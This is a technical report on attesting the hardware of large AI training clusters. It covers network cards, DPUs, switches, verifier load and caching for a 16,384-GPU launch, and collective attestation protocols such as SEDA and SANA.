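GB200 switch trays give a small example of the inconsistency that Nertney and Gilson mention. The five SPDM parts and the TPM produce different kinds of evidence. Although NVIDIA controls both Redfish and NVOS on these trays, the two interfaces use slightly different names for the same switch chip, and the NVOS command leaves out some fields unless the user asks for JSON output. A data center that buys equipment from several companies will have more such differences, and someone has to write and test verifier code for each.

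Policy is harder to standardize because it involves decisions as well as formats. Manufacturers can use shared formats for reference values to tell a verifier which firmware measurements they approve for a chip. Someone still has to decide what makes a rack acceptable, including whether 17 good nodes may start while the last one is being repaired, whether two switch trays may run different firmware versions, and whether an old switch bootloader matters if NVLink is encrypted. Two cloud providers could reasonably answer these questions differently, so a developer training across both would need to understand each provider's rules before comparing their verdicts.

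### AMD's racks and public deployments

AMD offers less to compare. *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* contrasts NVIDIA's racks with AMD's Helios, which AMD built on Meta's Open Rack Wide specification and announced in October 2025. According to the article, NVIDIA designs confidential computing into every component, while AMD prioritizes open standards. This difference in emphasis does not establish whether the GPUs and links in a Helios rack can run in a confidential mode together. A rack would need protection for the accelerators and the network between them, in addition to SEV-SNP on the processors.

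Open standards could help with inconsistent interfaces and would make it easier for someone other than the manufacturer to write a verifier. But they would not by themselves prove that a set of reports came from one rack.

Recent confidential deployments mostly run finished models. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes a service from the Canadian company Cohere that hides customers' data from both Cohere and the cloud provider. Cohere plans to publish the software so that independent auditors can check that it does not log or leak data, and Sina reports that the company also plans to add Confidential Bare Metal. Google's first confidential TPU system, which pairs its own AI chips with AMD processors, is also for inference, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. TechRadar suggests that Google chose AMD over its own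 Arm processor because Google's audited confidential software runs only on x86 machines.

No operator appears to have shown an outside party an attested training cluster of several racks. Sina names CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale as supporting NVIDIA's confidential computing, but this means only that customers can order the feature. A demonstration would need to give the outsider the evidence from every rack, a way to check that no part came from elsewhere, and enough information about the approved software to judge what it does.

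Attestation of a whole cluster would also have to cover the network between racks. The domain NVIDIA describes for Vera Rubin covers the GPUs and processors in one rack and the links among them. A training run larger than one rack sends gradients between racks over InfiniBand or Ethernet, through network cards that have their own firmware and, in some cases, their own operating systems.

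## ConnectX and BlueField: attesting the devices that carry training traffic

Gradients that leave an NVIDIA rack pass through a network card in the sending server, one or more switches, and a network card in the receiving server. The cards are usually from NVIDIA's ConnectX line. Many servers also contain a BlueField data processing unit (DPU), which is a network card with its own processor and operating system. The cloud provider typically uses the BlueField for storage, user traffic and management, while the ConnectX cards carry the traffic between GPUs.

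### What a hostile card could do

Training clusters save time with remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards copy data between two machines' memories without involving either operating system. A card therefore needs direct access to some of the server's memory, and often to GPU memory too. An attacker who replaced the card's firmware could read and alter every gradient the server sends unencrypted. The attacker could also try to read memory unrelated to networking, such as a stored disk key.

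Servers limit this with an IOMMU, hardware that blocks a device from any memory the operating system has not assigned to it. It offers little protection if the operating system assigns too much. A confidential virtual machine is stricter, because the processor normally keeps the card out of the machine's private memory. To send data, software has to copy it to a shared area that both the card and the host can read, so it has to encrypt the data first.

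Even with encryption, a hostile card can drop or delay messages, and small delays may look like ordinary congestion. If a training step takes five seconds and one card adds half a second to each step, a 30-day run would take 33 days, because every other worker has to wait for the delayed messages.

The card can also record when messages leave, how large they are and where they go. In a common form of all-reduce, $N$ workers form a ring and each sends this much data per step, where $S$ is the size of the full set of gradients:

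$$\frac{2(N-1)}{N} \times S$$

An observer who counts 280 gigabytes per step from each of 1,024 workers can work out that $S$ is about 140 gigabytes. At two bytes per gradient, the model has about 70 billion weights. Large runs usually split the model among GPUs, which makes the estimate harder, but the pattern of messages would still give clues.

### From the factory to the signing key

A ConnectX-7 proves its identity with seven certificates, numbered L1 to L7. According to NVIDIA's *ConnectX7 Certificates*, the first three come with the firmware image. NVIDIA adds L4 during production and stores it in write-protected memory, so L4 presumably identifies the individual card. At each boot, the card's root of trust and its privileged code create L5, L6 and L7. The card signs its measurements with the private key that matches L7.

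The boot-time certificates follow the DICE pattern. L5 contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first code that an update can change, while L6 and L7 contain hashes of the runtime firmware. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a similar chain that ends at L6. On both devices, NVIDIA puts these hashes in a certificate field that the official registry reserves for a different structure, so a verifier that strictly follows the registry might misread them.

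Customers can also install their own certificate chains alongside NVIDIA's. An operator could use its own chain to mark the cards it owns, which NVIDIA's certificates cannot do.

The server's management controller usually requests the evidence, using these SPDM commands:

1. GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES and NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS settle which protocol version, features and cryptographic algorithms the two sides will use.
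2. GET_DIGESTS returns short hashes of the card's certificate chains, so the controller can skip downloading a chain it already has.
3. GET_CERTIFICATE returns a full chain.
4. CHALLENGE sends a nonce, and the card signs its reply to prove that it holds the private key.
5. GET_MEASUREMENTS asks for the measurements, which the card signs together with a new nonce.

In an early ConnectX-7 firmware release, version 28.33, the last two commands did not work, and NVIDIA warned that the card would return a "not ready" response. A card with that firmware could present its certificates but could not prove that it held the matching key. NVIDIA's measurement tables start with version 28.38, so an operator would have to update an older card before attesting it.

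The verifier then needs the manifest, NVIDIA's file of reference values. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* shows how to request it from NVIDIA's online service with an identifier that combines the card's model and firmware release. According to NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)*, the format allows both signed and unsigned manifests. A verifier should reject unsigned manifests, because anyone who can tamper with the download could change the reference values.

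### What the manifest leaves out

NVIDIA lists each device's measurements in *ConnectX-7 Measurements*, *ConnectX-9 Measurements* and *BlueField-3 Measurements*, and marks the ones that the manifest covers:

| Device | In the manifest | Measured, but not in the manifest |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-7 | Boot code, runtime code, device model | Security settings in fuses and straps |
| ConnectX-9 | Firmware, firmware configuration, version numbers, debug-token status, device model | Hardware configuration, minimum security versions, debug-token details |
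| BlueField-3 | Firmware for the security controller, the network card and the Arm processor; device model | Rollback counters, security configuration |

Fuses are permanent settings inside the chip, and straps are electrical settings the chip reads at startup. The current ConnectX-8 table has the same version number as the ConnectX-9 table, 1.3.0, and NVIDIA publishes manifests for the ConnectX-8 too.

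NVIDIA probably omitted the BlueField-3 values because no published value would fit every card. It calls them "instance-based", which suggests that they differ from card to card. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* says that a manifest includes only measurements that affect a device's security, but that doesn't explain the omission of rollback counters, which stop a card from loading old firmware with known flaws.

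An operator could record these values when a card arrives and investigate if they change. This would catch later tampering, but a card that arrived with unsafe settings would pass every time. The operator would also need to record the values again after any firmware update that legitimately changes them.

The ConnectX-9 manifest checks for debug tokens, which unlock debugging functions. The card reports whether a token is in use and whether anyone has applied one since the last reset, and the manifest requires neither to be true. If a technician applied a token and then removed it, the card would therefore fail the check until it was reset. NVIDIA lists the same check for the ConnectX-7 under future firmware.

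### The operating system on a BlueField

Three of the BlueField-3's eleven measurements are hashes of firmware. None is described as covering the operating system, usually Linux, that runs on its Arm processor. The Arm firmware starts before the operating system, so the measurements appear to cover only part of the boot sequence.

BlueField supports Secure Boot, which can prevent the device from booting an operating system without an approved signature. But an old version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature, and Secure Boot does not give a remote verifier a hash to compare. It also does not cover programs that an administrator installs later, such as a virtual switch that controls where packets go.

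A BlueField-3 that passes attestation runs approved firmware, but its administrator, normally the cloud provider, could still install a program that copies traffic. A developer could demand separate evidence for the DPU's operating system, as for any other node. Without that evidence, it is safer to encrypt data before it reaches the DPU. NVIDIA marked an earlier edition of the BlueField-3 table as describing a future release, so operators have probably had little time to use even the firmware evidence.

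### BlueField Astra

In January 2026, NVIDIA announced BlueField Astra for its Vera Rubin NVL72 racks. In earlier designs, the provider's DPU controlled the network that connects users to the cluster, but software on the server's operating system configured the network cards that carried traffic between GPUs. A bare-metal customer controls that operating system, so they could interfere with the provider's network settings.

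Astra gives the newer BlueField-4 a direct connection to every ConnectX-9 in its compute tray. The provider sends network rules to the DPU through a separate port, the DPU programs the cards, and the cards enforce the rules in hardware. The customer can send data through the cards but cannot see or change how the provider has configured them.

This protects the provider and its other customers from a hostile tenant. It also helps the tenant somewhat, because an intruder in the server's operating system can no longer change the network rules. But NVIDIA says the DPU controls all network traffic in and out of the node, so an intruder who took over one BlueField-4 would control every card in the tray, as the provider's administrators do by design.

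NVIDIA's announcement does not describe a way for the tenant to check the DPU's software. NVIDIA's list of network devices with published manifests includes the ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 and the BlueField-3, but not the BlueField-4. If the BlueField-4's evidence also covers only firmware, a developer could verify every ConnectX-9 and still know little about the software that controls those cards.

### RFC 9683: attesting a switch

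Between racks, the traffic passes through Ethernet or InfiniBand switches, which are also computers with firmware and an operating system. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, set out a way to attest them. Their document, RFC 9683, applies RFC 9334 to switches and routers that contain a TPM:

1. The manufacturer gives the switch's TPM an identity key and a separate attestation key. It certifies both with the switch's serial number.
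2. The switch goes through a measured boot, which also covers its security settings.
3. The verifier opens an encrypted connection, and the switch uses its identity key to prove which device it is.
4. The verifier sends a nonce. The TPM signs the nonce and the register values with the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks that both certificates have the same serial number and manufacturer. It then appraises the log and the measurements in the usual way.

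The serial numbers prevent a simple relay attack. If an altered switch forwards the nonce to a healthy one, the report comes back with the healthy switch's serial number, which does not match the connection. The attacker could instead forward the whole connection, but the verifier would see the healthy switch's identity. The verifier needs a list of expected serial numbers to detect this. Fedorkow and colleagues also warn that someone could steal a TPM and put it in a counterfeit switch, which might then look genuine. The owner therefore has to protect the hardware physically.

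The procedure checks how the switch started but does not cover continuous checks of running software. Its freshness test measures only the time between the challenge and the reply, which is the first of the two intervals in RFC 9334's test, so it does not account for how long ago the switch booted.

Two switches can also attest to each other before they exchange traffic. Each switch has to store its own signed reference values, a policy for the other switch and the root certificates it trusts. This would avoid a central verifier, but Fedorkow and colleagues leave others to specify the details.

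### What switch makers offer

OpenConfig, a group of network operators that designs common management interfaces, sets out a detailed procedure for this approach in *TPM Enrollment and Attestation of Networking Devices for Device Owners*. The owner first checks the manufacturer's certificates, then issues its own for the same keys. Later checks therefore do not depend on the manufacturer's certificate service, and the owner can revoke a switch without the manufacturer. A new switch receives the owner's production credentials only after it passes its first attestation, similar to key release for a server.

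OpenConfig recommends measuring everything from the first instruction through the root filesystem, which holds the operating system's files, and excluding runtime data. This keeps the expected values the same across a fleet. But many switches can copy traffic from one port to another for troubleshooting, and an administrator can turn that on while the switch is running. A switch could therefore copy gradients to an attacker's machine and still have the approved measurements, so the owner needs to check the live configuration separately.

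Switches vary in how much they support. Mahabaleshwar (2026) describes Arista's version of the OpenConfig services, which verifies a switch's identity and inspects its TPM registers. NVIDIA's *TPM* lists measurements of the UEFI firmware, bootloaders, kernel and Secure Boot policy for the company's InfiniBand switches. The list omits the root filesystem, so it covers less than OpenConfig recommends. Cisco's Nexus 9000 switches have a hardware identity and integrity checks that can stop the boot process.

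SONiC is an open-source operating system for switches from many companies, and its protections depend partly on the hardware. Dell's *Sonic OS UEFI Secure Boot* says that Dell's edition has supported Secure Boot on selected switches since version 4.2.0. Secure Boot makes the switch reject unsigned software locally, but a remote verifier must also determine which signed version started.

### Whether to trust the switches

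If gradients cross the network unencrypted, the developer has to trust every switch on the path. One altered switch may carry traffic for hundreds of nodes, and its owner could read the gradients or change them to corrupt the model. Without encryption, it makes sense to require every switch to pass attestation before the run starts.

If each GPU or confidential virtual machine encrypts and authenticates its messages, a switch can only drop or delay them and observe their size and timing, as with the NVLink switches inside a rack. Attesting the switches prevents little of this, because a provider with approved switches can still unplug a cable, and someone who taps the fiber can record the timing without touching a switch.

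Where the encryption happens determines which devices the developer still has to trust. If the ConnectX card encrypts the data, the switches cannot read it but the card can, so the gaps in the card's manifest matter a great deal. If the virtual machine or GPU encrypts the data before it reaches the card, the card cannot read it either. If MACsec, a common standard for encrypting Ethernet links, runs separately on each cable, the developer still has to trust the switches, because every switch decrypts the data and encrypts it again.

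Encryption slows training, as the Blackwell benchmark showed inside one server, so some developers may choose to attest their switches instead. But attestation would only show how each switch started, whereas encryption keeps working if someone compromises a switch during the run. Encryption between GPUs or virtual machines is therefore the better protection against theft of the weights, and attesting the switches is a useful addition, mainly for reliability.

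### A network card that signs each message

Ordinary attestation shows which firmware a card started, but not which card sent a particular message. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network card that authenticates every message in hardware. The paper assumes that an attacker may control the server's processor, its operating system and the network, but that the card's manufacturer and physical package are trustworthy.

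A TNIC card attaches this code to each outgoing message:

$$\alpha = \mathrm{HMAC}_k(m \,\|\, c \,\|\, ID)$$

Here $m$ is the message, $c$ is a counter that goes up with each message, $ID$ identifies the card, and $k$ is a secret key for that session. The receiving card recomputes the code and passes the message to the server only if the code matches and the counter has the expected value. The card therefore detects if a hostile server or switch forges a message, replays an old one or changes the order.

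The card receives its keys only after its own attestation. The manufacturer burns a secret into the card, and the card's control software answers a nonce using a key certified with that secret. The supplier of the card's design then sends the session keys and the design over an encrypted connection. Giantsidi and colleagues used the program Tamarin to prove that a mathematical model of the protocol has the intended security properties, but the proof does not cover mistakes in building the chip.

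The counters also prevent a server from sending conflicting versions of the same message to different receivers, so a replicated service needs only $2f+1$ nodes to tolerate $f$ malicious ones, instead of the usual $3f+1$. For one malicious node, that means three nodes instead of four. Tolerating malicious nodes this way could improve the safety of a small service that keeps a training cluster's membership list, since CCF's consensus assumes that admitted nodes follow the rules.

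TNIC is less suited to training traffic. It authenticates messages but does not hide their contents, so gradients would still need encryption. The prototype uses a 100-gigabit connection, while a ConnectX-7 can run at 400. The receiver is also supposed to check a sender's work by simulating what the sender should have done, and Giantsidi and colleagues say that their method cannot convert systems whose behavior is not fully predictable. To check another worker's gradients, a training worker would have to recompute them, which would remove the benefit of dividing the work. A hostile server can therefore send a harmful gradient through a correctly working card, and the card will authenticate it.

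### When the switch does the adding

Some switches can perform part of the all-reduce, as NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches can with a feature called SHARP. Each worker sends its gradients to the switches, which add them up and return the total. A worker then sends about $S$ bytes per step, roughly half as much as in a large ring.

Using switches to add gradients is a serious problem for the argument that encryption removes switches from what the developer has to trust. With ordinary encryption, a switch needs either unencrypted gradients or the keys to decrypt them before it can add them. Message authentication does not solve the problem, because the total is a new message that none of the workers wrote. A worker can check that the total came from the switch, but not that the switch added correctly.

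Workers could hide their gradients with random masks that cancel out. Suppose three workers have gradients of 2, 5 and −1, and add masks of 7, −3 and −4. The switch receives 9, 2 and −5 and returns the correct total, 6, without exposing any worker's gradient. The switch can still see the total, but the workers could hide that too by using masks that add up to a secret number and subtracting it afterward. A hostile switch could also return 16 instead of 6, so the workers would need another way to check the result. Masks also work best with integer arithmetic, while gradients are usually floating-point numbers, which lose precision when a large mask is added to a small value.

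A developer who wants the switches to add gradients should therefore treat them as cluster members. Each switch should pass attestation before it receives a key, and the membership list should change when a technician replaces one. Otherwise, the developer can turn the feature off and add the gradients on the GPUs, which roughly doubles each worker's outgoing traffic.

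## Starting a job on 16,384 GPUs: the load on the verifier

Before a training job starts, a verifier has to judge the evidence from every server, and most of that evidence arrives within minutes. Take a job on 16,384 GPUs as an illustration. It fills 2,048 of NVIDIA's Hopper servers, each with eight GPUs, four NVSwitch chips and one confidential virtual machine. If each of these signs one report, the verifier receives this many:

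$$2{,}048 \times (8 + 4 + 1) = 26{,}624$$

Eight network cards per server, each signing its own report, would raise the total to 43,008.

### How long the checks take

*SECURETF* (Quoc, Gregor and colleagues, 2021) reports attestation times for a system that trains TensorFlow models inside Intel's SGX enclaves, tested on three servers. Verifying one enclave's report took about 280 milliseconds through Intel's remote service, but less than 1 millisecond with a verifier on the local network. The whole attestation, including the transfer of keys, took about 325 milliseconds with the remote service and 17 with the local verifier. Most of the difference came from several trips across the internet. Intel shut down that remote service in April 2025, so the remote times are now only historical.

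A verifier that handled 26,624 reports one at a time would take about two hours at 280 milliseconds per report, or about half a minute at 1 millisecond.

A real verifier would handle many at once. If it works on $k$ of $N$ reports at a time and each takes $t$ seconds, the total is roughly

$$T = \frac{N \times t}{k}$$

A remote check consists mostly of waiting for replies, so one machine can have many in progress. Schambach and colleagues provide a more recent measurement, for a virtual machine on Intel's TDX with one H200 GPU. The full exchange, from the moment the node starts collecting evidence until it receives a verdict, took 1.16 seconds on average over 100 runs. The table applies all three times to the example:

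| Measurement | Time each | Number | One at a time | 64 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX report, remote service (2021) | 280 ms | 26,624 reports | 2.1 hours | 1.9 minutes |
| SGX report, local verifier (2021) | 1 ms | 26,624 reports | 27 seconds | Under 1 second |
| TDX and one H200, full exchange (2026) | 1.16 s | 2,048 servers | 40 minutes | 37 seconds |

The last row is probably too low for this job, because each server has eight GPUs and four switches to check instead of one GPU.

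Producing the evidence also takes time, but the servers can all do it in parallel. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal for detecting cheating in Linux games, found that a desktop computer's TPM took 2.1 seconds to sign a report, and that sending and verifying it took another 0.7. If 2,048 servers had similar TPMs, they would all finish signing in about two seconds, and only the verification time would grow with the number of servers.

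### Rate limits on outside services

Request limits may delay a developer who uses a manufacturer's verifier. Intel (2025) allows 1,000 requests to Intel Trust Authority per five minutes, each up to 500 kilobytes, and may reject requests above that rate with an error.

Batching makes this manageable because one composite request to Intel can cover a virtual machine and its eight GPUs. The job then needs 2,048 requests, which take a little over ten minutes at the permitted rate. If every server also fetches a nonce from the same interface, the wait doubles. Sending a separate request for each of the 26,624 reports would take more than two hours, about as long as checking them one by one through the service from 2021.

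Nonces can expire during a long wait, so each server should request one when its turn comes, not when it joins the queue. A customer with 16,384 GPUs could presumably negotiate a higher limit, but should do so before launch day.

NVIDIA's remote verifier has also accepted batch requests, each covering several GPUs or several switches, since August 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*. Each reply contains an overall verdict and a separate signed result for every device. With one GPU request and one switch request per server, the job would need 4,096 requests.

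It is hard to predict how long those would take, because NVIDIA's public notices don't state the limit. NVIDIA announced that after August 15, 2025 it would slow requests that lack an API key, the code that identifies a customer. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* still describes keys as optional, but says that production systems will eventually need them. The terms for the free research version, NVIDIA (2025), provide it "as-is" and without enterprise support. That may be fine for testing one server, but not for a launch where a slowdown in the service would leave thousands of GPUs idle.

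### When every GPU must pass

Even a fast verifier will sometimes fail a healthy device, for example because a request timed out. If each GPU fails wrongly with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ pass is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.0001$ and $n = 16{,}384$, the chance that all the reports pass is about 19%, so a check that is right 99.99% of the time would hold up four out of five launches. If the same error rate applies to all 26,624 reports, the chance falls to 7%, and with 43,008 reports it is just over 1%.

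Making the check more reliable would not be a practical solution by itself, because a 99% chance that every GPU passes at the first attempt would require an error rate of about one in 1.6 million. But on average only one or two GPUs wrongly fail the check in each launch, so the operator has few servers to deal with.

The easiest remedy is to retry a failed attestation. If the second attempt is independent of the first, a healthy GPU fails both with probability $p^2$, or one in 100 million, and the chance that all 16,384 pass within two attempts rises to 99.98%.

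Retries won't fix failures with lasting causes, though. If one wrong failure in ten came from an outdated inventory entry for a replaced GPU, about 15% of launches would still stall until someone corrected the entry.

If 2,048 servers all time out and retry at the same moment, they recreate the overload that caused the timeouts, so each should wait a random interval before retrying. Every attempt needs a new nonce. The verifier should treat a timeout differently from a wrong measurement. A server with a wrong measurement will normally fail again, and if it passes on a retry, someone may have forwarded the second request to a healthy machine. The operator should keep the record of the first failure and investigate before releasing a key.

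The operator can handle lasting failures with spare servers. At the same error rate, about 0.08% of servers have at least one GPU that wrongly fails attestation. If the operator attests 2,053 servers instead of 2,048, there is about a 99% chance that at least 2,048 will pass, and the five spares add 0.24% to the size of the cluster. The operator would need about seven spares to cover wrong failures among the switches and virtual machines as well.

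Both calculations assume that failures are independent. If a new driver reaches every server before its reference values reach the verifier, all 2,048 servers fail attestation together, and so do the spares. An operator can reduce this risk by attesting a few servers with the new driver first.

The job could also start with the servers that have passed. Waiting an hour for one server idles the other 2,047, which wastes 16,376 GPU-hours. Whether the job can run without that server depends on how the training software divides the model. If each copy of the model is spread over 16 servers, the cluster holds 128 copies. One missing server disables a whole copy, so the job would start with 127 copies and lose about 0.8% of its speed. The late server can join at a later checkpoint, just as a replacement would for a server that fails during the run.

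### Manifests, certificates and caches

A local verifier avoids the limits on remote verification but still depends on manufacturers for reference values and revocation status. In the procedure Gu and colleagues traced, verifying each GPU requires several status requests and two files of reference values. Without a cache, 16,384 GPUs would require 32,768 file downloads, even though the job may need only two different files if all the GPUs run the same versions.

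Certificates benefit less from sharing. AMD issues a separate certificate for each physical processor at each firmware level, according to the IETF page on AMD's certificate service. If the example's servers use AMD processors, a cache would need at least 2,048 different certificates, and a new set after a firmware update. The cache has to collect them before the launch, or the first request for each certificate would still go to AMD.

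Intel's *Cache Fill Modes* describes three settings for Intel's caching software. The cache can contact Intel whenever information is missing or out of date, which requires a constant internet connection. It can instead download the information when the operator registers a new server and use only stored copies afterward. For a cluster with no internet access, staff can transfer the files by hand.

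NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a similar product, Trust Outpost, which stores reference values and certificate status at the customer's site. NVIDIA recommends it for very large or isolated installations, but customers need an agreement with the company to get it.

Edgeless Systems' *Caching attestation collateral* describes a cache for Contrast, the company's software for confidential containers, and gives vendors' rate limits and network errors as the reason for using it. The cache follows these rules:

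1. If it has a current copy of a file, it returns that copy.
2. If its copy is out of date, it asks the manufacturer for a new one. If the manufacturer does not answer, it returns the old copy.
3. If it has no copy and cannot get one, it returns an error.

This cache runs as an ordinary program, outside any confidential virtual machine. It needs no special protection because the manufacturers sign the files, and every Contrast component contains their root certificates and checks the signatures itself. An intruder who controls the cache cannot forge a certificate, but can withhold files or supply old ones. An old revocation list that has not yet expired would presumably pass these checks, even if the manufacturer had since revoked a stolen key.

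Reference values and revocation status need different caching rules. The correct measurements for a given firmware version rarely change, so an old copy is nearly as good as a new one, but revocation status is useful only if it is recent. Intel's sample results for NVIDIA GPUs include an entry that records whether the reply about a certificate's status contained the verifier's own nonce. A stored reply could not contain a new nonce, so a policy that requires a match would rule out caching these replies.

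### Refusing or admitting during an outage

If the status service is down and the cache has no recent answer, the operator must either refuse the servers or admit them without knowing whether the manufacturer has revoked their keys. Refusing them delays the job, which costs about $49,000 an hour for 16,384 GPUs at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour.

The case for refusing machines when the status service is unreachable is that an attacker may have caused the outage. If the cluster admitted them anyway, anyone with a revoked key who could block its connection to the service could get a machine admitted whenever they liked. One wrongly admitted machine could leak the weights, so refusing makes more sense for a new server whose status the cluster has never checked.

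For a server with a recent good status, a time limit on stored answers is a reasonable compromise. Suppose the cluster accepts stored answers for up to 24 hours. If it stored an answer at 11 a.m. and the manufacturer revoked the key at noon, the key would keep working until 11 a.m. the next day. A shorter limit reduces this risk, but a shorter outage can then stop a launch. Google's pushed revocation lists involve the same choice.

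### A verifier in every rack

An operator can also spread the checking over many verifiers. If each rack in the example holds four servers, there are 512 racks. A verifier in each rack would check 52 reports and send one signed summary to the key server, which would check 512 signatures instead of 26,624.

The key server now has to trust all 512 verifiers. Even if each can approve only machines in its own rack, one false approval is enough to give a hostile machine the cluster key, so the verifiers need attestation too. Quoc and colleagues run their local verifier inside an enclave, and the user attests it before giving it any keys.

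A summary can also hide the cause of a failure. If a rack's verifier reports only "fail," the operator loses 32 GPUs without knowing which of the 52 parts failed. Including each device's result in the summary avoids this with little overhead. If the verifier itself breaks, the rack's four servers cannot join until another verifier takes over, so a shared pool of verifiers is more reliable than one fixed to each rack.

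Each verifier also needs code to read every kind of evidence in the rack. Programs that read complex files from untrusted machines often have exploitable bugs. Trustee, an open-source verifier, has separate code for 11 kinds of evidence, and a flaw in the code for any one of them could let an attacker take over the whole verifier.

Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, propose to run this code in isolation. The request carries the evidence along with an identifier for the program that can check it. The process works like this:

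1. The verifier finds the program in its cache, in the request or in a public registry, and computes its hash.
2. It runs the program in a sandbox, which limits its computing time and keeps it away from the verifier's signing key. A program from an unknown author gets no network access.
3. The program checks the evidence and returns what it found.
4. The verifier compares the findings with a policy. The policy also has to approve the program's hash or the key that signed it.
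5. The verifier signs the result, which includes the program's hash.

The approval in step 4 is essential because without it an attacker could send a program that accepts everything. The verifier must also choose the policy independently of what the program returns. Otherwise, a malicious program could label its evidence as coming from an Intel processor, and the verifier would apply Intel's policy.

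The tests used processor evidence from AMD and Intel, with 50 runs per setting. The isolated programs checked evidence from Intel's TDX and SGX 3% and 7% faster than Trustee's existing code, mainly because they used a different verification library. For AMD, they took 3.67 times as long as the existing code. When the verifier supplied the cryptographic functions from outside the sandbox, they took 1.47 times as long, adding less than 3 milliseconds. At that speed, one verifier could check 2,048 AMD reports one after another in about 20 seconds.

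These times exclude network delays. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues expect downloads to account for most of the delay when the verifier has to fetch certificates, so they let a node attach its certificates to the request. This increases the size of a TDX request from 7 kilobytes to about 29. For 2,048 servers, the requests total about 60 megabytes, which is a small amount of data to send to avoid thousands of downloads during the launch.

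*TrustMee* reduces the damage a faulty checking program can do, but an approved program with a mistake can still accept bad evidence of the type it checks. The design relies on the sandbox, whose compiler has had two known bugs that could have let a program escape. *TrustMee* also does not stop someone from flooding the verifier with requests, so the operator still needs rate limits.

When a server has several kinds of evidence, one program can call another and combine the results. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues demonstrated this with a program that checks a container's policy and calls a second program to check the processor. They did not test NVIDIA's GPUs or switches.

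### Hash trees and short-lived tokens

A verifier can sign thousands of verdicts at once with a hash tree. It hashes each verdict, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, which it signs. A server proves that its verdict was in the tree by showing the verdict and the neighboring hash at each level. For 26,624 verdicts, the proof needs at most 15 neighboring hashes, or 480 bytes at 32 bytes each.

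The tree reduces the number of signatures, but the verifier must still check all 26,624 reports before building it. It adds no new party to trust, and it loses no detail if someone stores the individual verdicts, which are needed to tell which device failed. A signed hash of the list of accepted servers could also identify a membership epoch, since any change to the list would change the hash.

Hash trees save more work when most of the data stays the same between checks. In the desktop experiment from *TPM-Attest*, reading a log of about 8,000 entries and building its tree took 12.2 seconds the first time. Later checks reused the stored hashes and took 0.18 seconds.

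Short-lived tokens, a form of RFC 9334's passports, also reduce repeated checking. If the key server, the data store and the job scheduler would otherwise each request an appraisal of every server, tokens cut the number of appraisals from 6,144 to 2,048.

The token's lifetime limits how outdated a verdict can become. If an intruder takes over a server five minutes after its check, a one-hour token leaves the server with access for another 55 minutes. The token should also include the server's public key, so that nobody can use a copy on another machine.

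Shorter token lifetimes mean more work for the verifier. With one-hour tokens, 2,048 servers make about 171 renewal requests every five minutes. With ten-minute tokens, they make 1,024, slightly more than Intel's limit. The lifetime also determines how long the cluster can survive a verifier outage. If every token lasts ten minutes and the verifier is down for fifteen, all 2,048 servers lose access to anything that requires a valid token.

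A token that contains only a pass or fail verdict has the same problem as a rack summary. NVIDIA avoids this by returning a separate result for each device, which works if the results are labeled correctly. In some failure cases before October 2024, NVIDIA's service listed a GPU's error under a different name from the one given in its documentation, so software looking for the failed GPU might not have found it.

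### Collective attestation

Collective attestation, also called swarm attestation, goes further by letting large groups of small devices, such as sensors or drones, combine their own evidence. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin et al., 2024) reviews 40 such protocols, beginning with SEDA from 2015.

SEDA gives one answer for the whole group, healthy or not. In the review's classification, each device checks its own software against stored values, so the verifier has to trust the protected hardware in every device to do this correctly. The answer is small no matter how large the group is, but it does not identify which device failed. In the example, false failures among the GPUs alone would make the answer "not healthy" in about 81% of launches. The operator could then find one bad server in 11 more rounds by testing half of the group,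 then half of whichever part contains the failure, and so on.

SANA, from 2016, returns a list of the devices whose software differs. Hofmeier, Raguso and colleagues (2025), in *One For All*, describe how it works:

1. The network's owner gives the verifier a signed permit. It contains the hashes of acceptable software, a counter and an expiry time.
2. The verifier sends the permit and a nonce to one machine, which passes them to others. The messages spread through the network in the shape of a tree.
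3. Each device checks the permit, hashes its own software and signs the result together with the nonce and the counter.
4. Machines along the way combine the signatures into a single one and pass it back up the tree.
5. The verifier checks the combined signature against a combined public key for the whole network.

Combining signatures normally saves storage and network traffic but little checking time. SANA also saves checking time by assuming that nearly all devices sign the same message, so the verifier only has to deal with the exceptions. This suits a training cluster, whose servers should all run the same software. The machines that combine signatures need no secret keys, so a hostile one cannot forge a healthy answer, but it can drop the answers that pass through it. If the tree has eight main branches, a failure at the top of one would cut off about 256 servers.

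SANA was published with a security proof, but Hofmeier and colleagues found a gap when they modeled the protocol in Tamarin. The design did not specify what information the verifier starts with. If that does not include the owner's identity, an attacker can impersonate the network's owner. During the request for a permit, the verifier signs whatever number the other side sends, so the attacker can get a forged permit and forged device responses signed by sending them in place of random numbers. The attacker can then present a result that shows every device as healthy, although no device has checked anything.

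SANA's designers said they had assumed the verifier knew the owner's identity. With that assumption added, Tamarin proved that the verifier gets an accurate result. The proof covers networks of only two or three devices, because larger models exhausted the computer's resources, so it does not rule out problems in larger networks. Hofmeier and colleagues could not try the attack on a working system because SANA has no public implementation.

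A second danger is that, in the most popular scheme for combining signatures, an attacker who can register a specially chosen public key can make it look as if an honest device signed a message it did not sign. SANA includes a defense, and a cluster that used such signatures would need one too, such as requiring every new server to prove that it holds the private key for the public key it registers.

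Ahmadi and colleagues found a broader problem with comparing these protocols. Designers use "verifier" for machines with different jobs, including some that only collect results. Some protocols count a device that doesn't answer as unhealthy, while others report it separately. That difference would matter at a launch because an operator can retry a server that timed out but should investigate one with altered software. Ahmadi and colleagues defined nine security properties that would make such differences explicit, and used Tamarin to test one protocol, SIMPLE+, against them.

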